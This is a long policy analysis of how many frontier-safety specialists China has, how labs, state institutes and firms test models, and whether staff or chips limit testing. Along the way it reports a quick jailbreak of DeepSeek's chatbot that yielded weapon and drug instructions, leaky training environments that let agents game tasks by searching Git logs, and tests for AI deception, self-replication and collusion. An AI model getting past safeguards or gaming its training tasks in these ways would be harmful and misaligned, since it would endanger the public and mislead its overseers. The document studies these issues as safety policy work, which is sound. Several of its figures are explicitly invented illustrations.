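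CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that the main Chinese developers each have only five to ten full-time staff working on alignment and harm reduction. Across nine developers, that would be 45 to 90 people. CMLKevin and Sun run what they describe as one of the largest AI safety communities in China, and their estimate fits Z.ai's own figure of "10+" for its Safety Center. It is still a loose estimate, and "harm reduction" could include a good deal of content safety. They are also raising money for a project that would place their own staff inside the labs, so they benefit if the labs look understaffed.

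If the 20 university groups on Concordia's list had ten members each, mostly doctoral students, they would add 200 people, for a total of about 250 to 290.

By the strictest definition, the number of frontier-safety specialists in China is unknown. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, nine of which had results at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

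These figures probably understate how much testing happens. The 857 releases presumably include many small variants that don't each need their own evaluation, and a company can test in private. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* finds that many Chinese labs withhold the details of their internal safety tests. At least some people in China qualify as frontier-safety specialists, including the engineers at Z.ai who ran cyber benchmarks on GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights. A few dozen in the whole country seems plausible, but that is a guess that nobody outside the companies could check.

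| Who counts | Rough number in China | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authors of a frontier-safety paper in the past year | 1,000 to 2,000 | Concordia's paper counts, with invented figures for authors per paper |
| Full-time researchers, including doctoral students | 250 to 290 | CMLKevin and Sun's estimate for nine companies, plus an invented ten people per university group |
| People who have tested a near-frontier model before release | Unknown, perhaps dozens | Guess from published test results |

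A comparison with the rest of the world is also uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from a careers-advice nonprofit, estimates that there are "only a few hundred" full-time technical safety researchers worldwide, based on staff numbers at organisations in the field. A related figure in the same passage dates from 2021, so the estimate is probably well out of date.

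The number appears to be higher now, judging by spending. Nick Corvino, who wrote the October 2026 ChinaTalk essay on China, puts Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250 million to $600 million a year. If half of that paid for technical researchers at a full cost of $300,000 each (both invented assumptions), it would support about 400 to 1,000 people, excluding employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The world total is therefore probably above a thousand, and China's share of full-time researchers could be substantial if doctoral students count. Its share of people who have tested a model before release is almost certainly much smaller, because American and British testers have done that work for longer and on more models.

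### The supply of general AI researchers

China has no comparable shortage of AI researchers in general. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, sampled researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, for 2019 and 2022. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that the share who took their first degree in China rose from 29 per cent to nearly half. The share working at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 per cent, while the share at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 per cent. DeepSeek alone credited nearly 300 researchers and engineers on its V4 model.

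Many researchers from China work abroad, and most of them stay there. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked 100 people from the 2019 sample who came from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still in the United States and ten had moved to China. If, hypothetically, 50 Chinese safety specialists worked at American labs, five would return to China within six years at the same rate.

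A few returning researchers can still make a large difference. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. If a Chinese lab wanted an evaluation team, an experienced evaluator returning from abroad could train one.

### How long retraining would take

The alternative is to retrain general AI researchers, and some of the work is easy to learn. AISI's testing software is free, and so is Anthropic's tool for generating tests of behaviour. A competent machine-learning engineer could probably learn to run published benchmarks within weeks. Engineers who build AI agents already know much of what elicitation requires, because their job is to get models to use tools well and recover from mistakes.

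Concordia's lists suggest that established researchers can move into frontier safety within about a year. Four groups that weren't on its list in October 2023 had at least three frontier-safety papers by May 2024. An older forum post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, claimed that only one group in China did technical alignment work and that its founder funded it himself. The writer may have ignored university groups, but the claim would be hard to make now in any case.

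The judgement needed to interpret mixed results, like those for Mythos 5, takes longer to acquire, because people learn it by working through several such cases. A new evaluator at a company that releases three models a year gets only three rounds of practice a year. Biology expertise takes even longer, because an engineer can't gain years of laboratory experience from a course. A lab would do better to hire a virologist and pair her with an engineer. China has plenty of virologists, though probably few have worked with AI models.

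Open-weight models make it easier to train safety specialists in China than it might be elsewhere. Anyone with enough chips can download GLM-5.3, remove its refusals and spend months finding out what it can do, without working at Z.ai or getting its permission. A university group could give its students almost all the experience of pre-release testing this way, except working to a release deadline. Outside researchers cannot do this with the strongest American models.

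The most likely bottleneck is a shortage of people to learn from. Suppose China has 30 experienced testers, and each tester can train two others a year while doing their own job. China would have 90 testers after one year and 270 after two, twice what nine developers would need in the earlier example. These numbers are invented, and they hold only if every tester is willing to teach, nobody leaves, and a year of training is enough. But they suggest that the shortage could last a couple of years, rather than a decade, once companies decided to end it. It would still be an obstacle for a lab that wanted to test a model next month.

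### Why few people make a career of it

When Corvino lived in Beijing, he met many talented people who would have liked to work on AI safety full-time. He writes that a graduate in San Francisco or London can make a well-paid career of it, but that in China it is "more of a hobby." If he is right, more people want to do this work than there are jobs for them. That weakens the idea that the labs can't recruit, although interested people may know nothing about testing.

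Corvino blames the shortage on a lack of money, which he traces to charity law. The Charity Law of 2016 gave Chinese charities a clear legal status and tax incentives, and in return they must register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. Article 4 puts charitable work under Communist Party leadership. Corvino presents that clause as part of the 2016 law, while EconoTimes traces the wording to a 2023 amendment. Corvino argues that the government wants private money to pay for services it already approves of and does not want independent groups to set their own agenda.

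Another law from 2016 limits foreign money. A foreign nonprofit must either register an office in China, under the oversight of the public-security authorities, or work through a Chinese partner. Money for a temporary project must pass through the partner's bank account. Shawn Shieh of ODI, a British charity, found that many Chinese nonprofits used to get 80 to 90 per cent of their funding from abroad, but within a few years of the law they got that share from Chinese sources. An American funder that wanted to pay for 20 safety researchers in Beijing would have to follow these rules.

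Domestic donors haven't filled the gap. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77 per cent of the Chinese total, while individuals gave 67 per cent of the American total. This probably makes it harder to fund an unusual cause like AI safety in China, since one rich person can back an idea that a company's board would reject. Corvino points out that China has 539 billionaires and that one or two of them could pay for a whole field.

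The evidence for his explanation is incomplete. He says that independent safety work in China has "basically no money," but EconoTimes notes that none of the published figures show how much independent groups receive. Scientific research of all kinds received 14.6 billion yuan (roughly $2 billion) in donations in 2023. Corvino's estimate of Western safety philanthropy equals 12 to 30 per cent of that.

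The law also seems to allow some private funding of safety work. Liang Wenfeng, whose fortune The Straits Times put at US$55 billion, could presumably endow a safety centre at a Chinese university with a tiny fraction of it, and nothing in the rules Corvino describes would obviously stop him. Restrictions on charities therefore explain the absence of independent organisations better than the absence of specialists.

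Charitable funding affects the labs only indirectly, because companies pay their own staff. DeepSeek doesn't need a grant to employ 15 testers. But independent organisations give people somewhere to learn. In the United States, someone can test models at METR for two years and then take those skills to a developer. Chinese graduates have few such places to learn, so a company that wants an experienced tester has to train one or hire from a rival.

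### Universities and the state

Most people who learn frontier safety in China probably do so as doctoral students, since 20 of Concordia's 28 key groups are at universities. Corvino calls this route underfunded but gives no figures for stipends or grants. If each of the 20 groups produced two graduates a year, a figure assumed here for illustration, 40 new people would look for safety jobs each year. To hire them all, the nine company teams, which have 45 to 90 people in total on CMLKevin and Sun's estimate, would have to grow by between 44 and 89 per cent in the first year, so on these numbers jobs would be scarcer than qualified people.

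The state is the main alternative employer. Corvino lists the largest state safety institutions as Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (a think tank under the industry ministry) and TC260, the standards committee that drafted the voluntary safety framework. None of them works mainly on safety. The Beijing academy trains its own models, and Shanghai AI Lab builds the InternLM models alongside running a dedicated safety programme. Safety staff compete for money and chips with colleagues who do other work, much as they would inside a company.

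The Carnegie Endowment describes the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. According to Corvino, it had no staff or budget of its own when it launched in February 2025 and, instead of creating new posts, drew on people who already worked at Tsinghua, the Beijing academy and elsewhere. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025) describes it mainly as a voice for China abroad, without the means to do much research or testing itself. Britain's AISI, by contrast, employs its own testers, who gain experience on the newest models.

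Corvino also thinks state employers are a poor fit for a new field. Young researchers in the West can join a small nonprofit and spend years on a question that no government or company cares about, whereas state institutions value credentials and seniority. This may matter less for testing than for research, because testing a model for cyber abilities is no longer a niche interest.

### The pull of capability work

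Inside the companies, safety work competes with work to improve the models. Employees of Chinese labs told CMLKevin and Sun that project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities and that slowing the development cycle is widely considered too costly. This agrees with Graylin and colleagues' finding that the labs treat safety as a matter of compliance.

One example is checking training environments, the automatically scored practice tasks on which companies train AI agents. Xiaomi, the phone maker, published the environments for its MiMo-V2.6 models, and two-thirds of the environments had leaks in their Git logs, which record past changes to a project's code. An agent can search these logs for clues instead of solving the task. Finding such faults takes patience and ordinary engineering skill, which Chinese labs have in abundance, but according to CMLKevin and Sun, the labs assign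 too few people to the work. At least for this kind of work, the shortage of staff comes from the labs' priorities rather than a lack of rare expertise.

Capability teams also want safety specialists. Getting a model to show its full ability in a test is much the same job as building software that helps it perform well for customers, and DeepSeek has been hiring people to build such software. A good evaluator can therefore move to a product team without retraining, probably for more money. There seem to be no public figures comparing the pay of safety and capability researchers in China. But if Tencent offers some of ByteDance's data staff three times their previous pay, someone with years of experience testing agents should be able to negotiate higher pay too.

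### Working with foreign groups

Chinese researchers could learn from testers in Britain and the United States, but both countries have made this harder. Since 2020, Chinese students have needed security vetting to take postgraduate AI courses in Britain, according to 80,000 Hours, and the American authorities have looked more closely at Chinese researchers' backgrounds. The United States also restricts trade with Z.ai, Huawei and SenseTime, and researchers who work for these companies may later find it harder to get an American security clearance or join sensitive projects with American partners.

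Official cooperation has been limited as well. The network of national AI safety institutes left China out when it began, and China's place in the network's joint tests was uncertain, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). In March 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that China was urging a boycott of a top American AI conference over a sanctions-related ban. Many researchers meet future collaborators and employers at conferences.

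Chinese safety specialists still have contact with American labs. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that a delegation from Concordia AI briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026. Meetings like this help each side understand the other's concerns, but they are too short to teach anyone to run an evaluation. Published methods probably help Chinese testers more, since they can read American system cards and download the testing software without needing a visa.

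### Signs of growth

Chinese standards bodies are creating work for specialists, though much of it is not closely related to testing frontier models. TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety, according to Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China. Corvino calls it arguably the most consequential AI safety body in the country, but says that it has few positions. Another standards body has published a 90-page report on the safety of AI agents that maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, according to the newsletter's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. People will be needed to write those standards, and companies will need staff who understand them.

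Measures issued in April 2026 also require companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees. This will make safety part of more people's jobs, but committee members review other people's projects and may have no technical background.

It is hard to tell how much the state is spending. Chinese experts were already discussing minimum funding levels for safety research in 2024, according to Concordia's report of that year. Shanghai AI Lab's share of the papers, and the Shu'an safety platform it released in 2026, show that some public money reaches the field. Private firms also sell safety services, but many mainly help developers with the content filing, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*.

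New safety jobs at the developers would matter most, because company staff can test a model before anyone else sees it. ByteDance's new department and DeepSeek's November job advertisements are the clearest examples so far, though neither may involve much frontier testing. Engineers may be moving faster than their employers. CMLKevin and Sun write that the students on their AI safety courses are often lab employees, and that several labs have shown interest in help with faulty training environments. A manager who wanted evaluators could start with these employees, though a course taken alongside a full-time job won't make an engineer an experienced evaluator.

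## Testing by institutes and firms outside the labs

A lab short of safety specialists could let specialists at other organisations test its models. If a model is open-weight, they don't need the lab's permission. State-backed institutes, a safety organisation and several companies in China already test models built by others. How much this helps a lab with a small team depends on which risks the testers look for and whether they see the model before the public does.

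### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Triolo, writing in Graylin and colleagues, says that Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains the InternLM models, may be the most technically capable tester of frontier models in China. Its evaluation system, OpenCompass, covers hundreds of benchmarks for text and for text combined with images. Researchers can use it to run the same tests on open and closed models and to compare successive generations. Triolo likens OpenCompass to Western platforms that rank models on general quality. Most such benchmarks do not test whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

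The laboratory studies dangerous abilities separately. It and Concordia AI drew up a framework for managing frontier risks in 2025, and the laboratory's researchers then tested recent models against the framework in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between models. Under the framework, a model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one that crosses a red line should not be developed further or deployed. No model crossed a red line, but some crossed yellow lines.

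In February 2026 the researchers added tests, including one for whether a model can copy itself when computing resources are scarce. They also examined whether agents become less safe as they add to their own memory and tools, and monitored OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly in China early that year.

Developers with small teams rarely publish this kind of frontier-safety work. But the researchers chose the red lines themselves, and a model may stay below one only because the testers didn't draw out its full ability. The laboratory also has no power to enforce the framework by making other developers stop.

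### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI, led by chief executive Brian Tse, is much smaller than the Shanghai laboratory and doesn't train large models. It built its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform because one-off tests by outsiders don't show how risks change over time.

The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers and four types of risk. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, the highest "Risk Index" reached by any model rose over a year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control.

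The index evidently reflects safeguards as well as ability, since OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models scored consistently low despite being among the most capable. Scores for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell, at least for cyberattacks. That could mean the companies trained their newer models to refuse more requests, which would make their chatbots safer but do much less to make the open weights safer.

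In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, at the Shanghai conference. In August it announced that the risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the rise may come from changes to the tests between versions, so comparing it with the previous year's 31 per cent is risky.

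The monitor gives developers such as DeepSeek a free second assessment of their models, including in biology and chemistry, where few Chinese developers publish anything. Its weakness is that it mostly has to test models that are already available, because it compares models across the industry.

### The state think tank CAICT

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, describes the yearly round. Companies register their models, and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publishes results. An industry alliance helps recruit participants. Companies probably take part largely because a good result reassures customers.

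In July 2025 CAICT published assessments of 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek.

| CAICT's rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

These tests measured how safely the models write and handle computer code, so a "high risk" rating does not indicate whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. CAICT also anonymises most of the results it reports, which makes them less useful to customers and puts little public pressure on developers.

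In work closer to content safety, CAICT and the Chinese payments company Ant Group tested the full-size version of DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6 per cent of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories. CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk". A filter that checked only R1's final answers would miss it. CAICT also found that the rate at which one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content rose by 200 per cent when testers tried to induce such content.

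CAICT's stated scope has since become much wider. In 2025 it had published results only on hallucinations and the security of coding models, according to AI Safety in China. Version 2.0 of the benchmark, released on 10 February 2026, added the frontier risks of deception, loss of control, model self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as tests for AI agents and for particular industries, such as energy and finance. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on a user's own device. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

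The tests that CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. They included AI smartphones, development platforms and coding models. It wasn't clear when CAICT would test systematically for the new frontier risks. In its January 2026 report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, CAICT acknowledged that testing AI for safety was becoming more difficult.

### Institutes and universities in Beijing

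The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Zeng Yi, concentrates on which risks testers should look for. Its ForesightSafety Bench covers AI agents' autonomy, AI in science, robots, and catastrophic and existential risks. Triolo thinks researchers in Shanghai, by contrast, are building more of the technical tools for testing. The Beijing institute has also released a tool for auditing the security of OpenClaw. The range of risks the benchmark covers doesn't show how hard its tests are, and Triolo gives no scores for particular models.

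The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a separate organisation that trains its own models. In May 2026 it released FlagSafe, a safety platform built with Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and others. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) describes three areas of work: attacking models, defending them, and "white box" research, which examines what happens inside a model. People outside the company that trained a model can do white-box research on it when its weights are open.

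University researchers sometimes find faults that a developer has missed. After DeepSeek released R1, a group at Peking University found that the phrase "the distance between two paths in a tree" could make the model reason endlessly, as could random garbled characters, according to ChinAI. Someone could exploit this to waste a company's computing power.

### Companies that sell safety testing

Much of the commercial market helps companies file their models with the internet regulator. Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk contacted sellers on Taobao, China's largest shopping site, pretending to represent a student start-up with a modified Qwen model. They quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to file a generative AI service for him. One promised to write the documents in 15 working days and give a full refund if the regulator rejected them. The filing includes a safety report of more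 than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms.

A developer with a small team could buy help with its paperwork for much less than an engineer's annual salary, but its own staff would still have to improve the model.

RealAI sells adversarial testing and monitoring after release, and its researchers also study loss of control and how models work internally. BotSmart tests models for "ideological alignment" and uses its own model to judge their answers. Baidu, ByteDance and the internet company NetEase have built similar services, often by extending their cybersecurity products.

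Z.ai, then called Zhipu, said publicly that it uses NetEase's services to assess dangerous capabilities before release. This is the clearest case of a Chinese developer getting outside frontier testing early enough to act on the results. SenseTime has signed a cooperation agreement with RealAI.

It is hard to know how thorough the NetEase assessments are. The fine-tuning tests that Z.ai has reported covered only deception and autonomy. NetEase may have tested for other risks with less demanding methods, such as asking dangerous questions and recording the answers. From those answers, Z.ai could learn whether its model refuses, but much less about what a determined user could get from the weights.

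RealAI wouldn't tell Corvino how many customers it had. BotSmart claims that China's AI safety market was worth more than 89 billion yuan in 2024 and could reach 242 billion by 2028, figures Corvino considers inflated. He says regulators have done little in response to leading Chinese companies' weak results on frontier-risk benchmarks, so developers have little reason to buy deeper tests. He thinks demand for serious adversarial testing could grow if the authorities made companies liable for what their AI agents do. The testing firms would then have to find specialists to do the work.

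### Why China's safety association does not test models

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched as a network without its own staff. Its members, which include Tsinghua University, the Beijing academy and CAICT, keep their own programmes. The association's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

It mainly represents China in international discussions and also advises the government. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) see two advantages for Beijing in its network structure. The government doesn't have to choose a winner among rival institutes, and China can take part in talks about frontier risks without imposing binding safety requirements on its developers. Canada, France and India also built their safety institutes from existing organisations.

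In July 2026 the association held a closed-door discussion of frontier safety and critical infrastructure at the Shanghai conference, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Such discussions can help experts agree on what to test, but they don't produce test results. A lab that wanted its model tested would presumably have to approach a member, such as CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory or the Beijing academy. Singer and colleagues report that these members' evaluations range from checks for content that China considers harmful to its image to tests of whether a model could give advice on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

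### What outsiders cannot supply

The value of an outside test depends largely on what the developer lets the testers see.

| What testers can use | What they can find out | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The public chatbot | Whether the model and its filters refuse harmful requests | Anyone |
| Published weights | What the model can do once its refusals are gone | Anyone with enough chips, after release |
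| The finished model before release | The same, while the developer can still change its plans | Testers the developer invites |
| Checkpoints and training records | When a dangerous ability appeared, and whether later training hid it | Usually only the developer |

Checkpoints are copies of a model that engineers save during training. If a finished model fails a hacking test but a checkpoint from before its safety training passes, the model probably still has the ability and has learned not to show it. If every checkpoint fails too, the model more likely lacks the ability. Comparing checkpoints also shows how fast an ability is growing. Outsiders without checkpoints can partly make up for them by retraining an open-weight model to remove its refusals, but they can't see how its abilities developed during the original training.

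Outsiders in China also appear to have no right to see a model before its release. Triolo finds little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand early access from Alibaba, DeepSeek or other developers, or that its findings automatically affect the regulator's approval. A SemiAnalysis review, reported by The Indian Express, found no binding duty on developers to assess risks based on a model's capabilities. According to Ding's summary, Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, has said that frontier regulation doesn't require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government.

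AI Safety in China describes a proposal by two lawyers at Tongji University for a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-source AI, staffed by people from industry, safety research and government. They argue that China currently lacks adequate means to assess these risks. Until such a centre exists, outside testers need an invitation from the developer, who decides what the tests cover and how long they last.

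Outside testers can warn the company or the public, but even well-informed ones can't delay a launch, because that decision belongs to people inside the company. The British and American testers apparently found the weaknesses in Kimi K3's safeguards before Moonshot published the model's weights, and Moonshot published the weights anyway.

The company also needs its own staff to fix what outsiders find. If a tester shows that a model gives useful advice on poisons, post-training engineers have to create new training examples, retrain the model, check that it still does everything else well and test it again. At a developer with few staff, the same engineers may be preparing the next release. Outside testing that finds problems can therefore add to their work, at least in the short term.

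### When the tester is also a competitor

Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models, which makes it a better tester but also gives other developers a reason not to share theirs. DeepSeek might hesitate to give the laboratory unreleased weights because the laboratory's researchers could learn from them. The laboratory might also judge competitors too harshly or its own models too leniently. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs the working group on AI safety at TC260, the standards committee. There is no evidence that he has used that position to favour the laboratory, but a rival could reasonably worry that he might.

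ByteDance and Baidu both build models, so they have a conflict of interest when they sell testing services. Independent testing firms have a different one, because a company that pays for a test can go elsewhere if it dislikes the results. Concordia AI avoids the first conflict, and CAICT seems to as well. But CAICT needs companies to keep registering, which may help explain why it anonymises so many results.

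METR and AISI show that testers can gain skill without building frontier models, but only with generous access to companies' models. Independent testers in China probably have to rely mainly on open-weight models.

### New specialists or the same ones

Outside testing could make much better use of China's few specialists. The invented lab described earlier has five specialists, who could complete 13 tests by hand in eight weeks. If outsiders did two of the three specialist-weeks that each test needs, the same five people could complete all 40 tests. This would take ten outside specialists over the eight weeks. The outside team could serve five labs in a year if their releases didn't coincide, whereas five labs that each hired ten extra specialists would need 50. The team would also get five rounds of practice a year, more than most evaluators inside a single company get.

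These gains depend on outsiders having time, and many of them already work for several bodies. CnAISDA borrows its experts from its members. CAICT's Wei Kai is a vice-chair of the TC260 group that Zhou leads. Concordia AI helped write the framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory uses in its tests. FlagSafe brought together existing research projects from several institutions. Adding up the staff of all these bodies and projects would count some specialists two or three times.

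Outside testing brings in some new people, especially in cybersecurity. The TC260 group's other vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and the state's information-security testing centre. Organisations like these have experts who know how attackers work, even if few have tested AI models. Security companies have more such experts, and Z.ai drew on security companies as partners for GLM-5.3. Universities also train new testers through projects such as FlagSafe, and Concordia AI said in spring 2026 that seven people were joining its team, some to work on safety testing.

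The gap is larger in biology. None of these testers specialises in biosecurity, as SecureBio does in the United States, although several include biological risks in their tests. They might give a Chinese lab a set of questions to test whether its model could help design a pathogen, but the lab would probably struggle to find an outside team with virologists, unpublished laboratory data and experience of testing AI models.

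A lean lab would also need at least one or two in-house specialists to use outside testing well. They would have to choose the testers, prepare a version of the model without refusals, and notice when a score looks reassuring only because the testers ran out of time. For most lean developers, hiring them would be a much smaller task than building a full evaluation team.

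## The argument that people matter more than chips, and the objections

The staffing explanation for the lean developers' limited safety testing has four premises:

1. Lean developers do little frontier testing.
2. The tests they leave out need specialists more than chips.
3. The developers can't easily get those specialists.
4. With more specialists, they would test more.

The explanation fails if any of these four premises is false. If the labs test a great deal in private, there is no gap to explain. If the missing tests mostly need processors, the shortage is of chips. If the labs could easily hire testers and haven't, or would leave new testers with nothing to do, the labs' priorities are limiting the testing. If each premise had a 70 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be only 24 per cent. They aren't independent, because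 a lab that doesn't value testing probably won't try to hire testers either, but the argument can still be doubtful even if each premise is plausible.

### Do lean developers do little frontier testing?

The best evidence that people matter more than chips is SemiAnalysis's count, in which only 31 of 857 Chinese models (3.6 per cent) had published safety results, nine of them by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models, according to The Indian Express. The remaining 13 presumably came with safety statements too general to count.

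According to the Arabic-language news site Arab48, the researchers read model cards, launch notes and technical reports, looking for a number or a substantive conclusion about a named model. They did not count a company's general claim that it had trained its model to be safe. They also didn't extend a result for a main model to its other sizes and versions, so the share of models with a published result looks lower than it would if they had counted families of models. If each family had eight versions and the 31 results all came from different families, there would be about 107 families, and 29 per cent of them would have a published result. SemiAnalysis warned against using its figures to rank the companies by safety, because the companies name and count their versions differently.

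The count is also too generous because a toxicity or privacy score was enough to qualify. If any of the 31 models qualified only that way, fewer than 31 have published frontier tests. There is no matching count for American developers, so the 3.6 per cent figure can't show how far behind the Chinese companies are.

One objection is that a company can test a model and publish nothing. SemiAnalysis accepts this and treats its figures as a measure of what outsiders can check. Some unpublished testing certainly happens. CAICT tested two DeepSeek models in 2025 and anonymised most of its findings, and Z.ai has used NetEase to assess dangerous capabilities. Companies have good reasons to keep such work private, since a bad result is embarrassing and a strong score on a hacking test might attract a regulator's attention.

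Outsiders can get round the lack of disclosure by testing the released models. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes how researchers at China Media Project took about five minutes to get DeepSeek's chatbot to give accurate instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives. Getting past the safeguards of some models that Britain's AISI tested took up to seven hours. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave answers similar to DeepSeek's.

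But this is weaker evidence of missing tests than it seems. Lingua Sinica also notes that DeepSeek's own technical papers put R1's jailbreak rate at up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek's staff had therefore found the weakness themselves, and the company released the model anyway, with a filter on its own service. More testers would have found a problem the managers already knew about.

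Better evidence for the premise comes from what DeepSeek's staff told Niko McCarty about red-teaming, and from Z.ai's admission that GLM-5.3's cyber ability grew faster than it expected. The premise is probably true of biology and loss of control, where even Z.ai has published little. It is less certain for cyberattacks, which the labs have commercial reasons to test. Being small can't be the whole explanation, because SemiAnalysis's nine companies include Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, and none of these had published dangerous-capability tests across all three areas either.

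### Do the missing tests need specialists more than chips?

Several people in Shanghai told Graylin the opposite, that labs short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on safety. He gives no figures for how many tests a lab has dropped or how many GPU-hours those tests would have needed.

The complaint makes some economic sense. Graylin reports that text chatbots earn little in China and that a growing share of the labs' revenue comes from customers abroad. A chip can't serve those customers while it is running safety tests. When chips are scarce, managers will cut work that brings in no money and isn't compulsory, such as frontier testing.

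Testing needs only a small share of a company's chips, however. The invented lab's 40 hand-run tests need 80,000 GPU-hours. A company that set aside one per cent of its 10,000 chips for the eight weeks before a release would have about 134,000. A company with 2,000 chips would need to set aside three per cent. Even the heavily automated version, at 200,000 GPU-hours, would take only 1.5 per cent of 10,000 chips over the same period. A manager who says there are no chips for testing usually means that the company values other uses more.

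These figures could be too low. They use an invented estimate of the computing power each test needs, and Anthropic's published limits leave out the chips that run the model while it reasons. A very large model also needs many chips just to load, and testing is busiest just before a launch, when the company also needs chips to prepare its service. If tests needed ten times more computing power, the company with 2,000 chips would have to use 30 per cent of them for eight weeks, and its staff would have good reason to complain. For tests like the RNA exercise, where laboratory data and people who understood the results were scarce, computing power would still be a modest part of the difficulty even at ten times the amount.

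#### Engineers who adapt models to domestic chips

Another objection is that the shortage of chips causes part of the shortage of staff, because engineers have to spend time adapting models to domestic chips. They rewrite the routines that run a model's calculations, check that the answers still match and tune the system until it is fast enough. One practitioner described Huawei's chips to Graylin as "less than H100," referring to a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022.

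Safety testing could suffer early in this process. Triolo, in the same collection, expects Moonshot to keep its main training runs on Nvidia chips, whose software is more mature and makes researchers more productive. He thinks Moonshot and Alibaba would first move other work, such as fine-tuning and running finished models, to Huawei's machines. Safety tests mostly involve running a finished model, so they may be among the first jobs to move. Testers would then have to work out whether a low score came from the model or from a fault in the adapted software.

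Suppose the invented lab's five specialists each have eight weeks for testing, but two of them must spend all of that time adapting work to domestic chips. The other three supply 24 specialist-weeks, enough for eight tests. If the lab got foreign chips that needed no adapting, all five could test and would complete 13. Hiring two more specialists would have the same effect, and so would hiring two engineers to take over the adaptation.

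In this example, staff are the binding constraint by the definition used so far, but more foreign chips would still lead to more tests. The simple formula doesn't capture this because it treats staff time as fixed. Hausmann and colleagues' method has the same gap because it leaves out how easing one obstacle affects the others. The claims that the lab needs people and that it needs better chips could therefore both be right.

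How much this matters depends on who adapts the models to new chips, and nobody has published figures on that. The work takes engineers who understand hardware, and few of them would otherwise be writing biology tests. Freeing them would help with elicitation and running the tests, but not with virology. Some of the work is also voluntary. DeepSeek has made its V4 model work on several domestic chips, including Huawei's, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). 联合早报 reported that DeepSeek was recruiting chip designers in November. The November rule on rented computing power will probably mean more of this work in 2027 for labs that have been renting Blackwell machines abroad.

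### Can the labs get specialists?

The argument that people matter more than chips is that few people in China have tested a near-frontier model before its release, and the labs that want them would be competing for the same few dozen. The objection is that DeepSeek has raised more than RMB 150 billion since the spring, and ten well-paid testers would cost it almost nothing by comparison.

DeepSeek's job advertisements don't show that it has trouble finding evaluators. Its June notice listed 33 positions, including jobs building data centres in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode. The roughly 150 jobs in September were all in engineering, with none in AI research, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek hires 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, application*. The head of the hiring team named evaluation tasks among the things growing fast at DeepSeek. In November the company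 wanted people to find gaps in its agents' abilities and judge how well the agents finished office tasks. This work is close to elicitation, but its aim is to improve the product.

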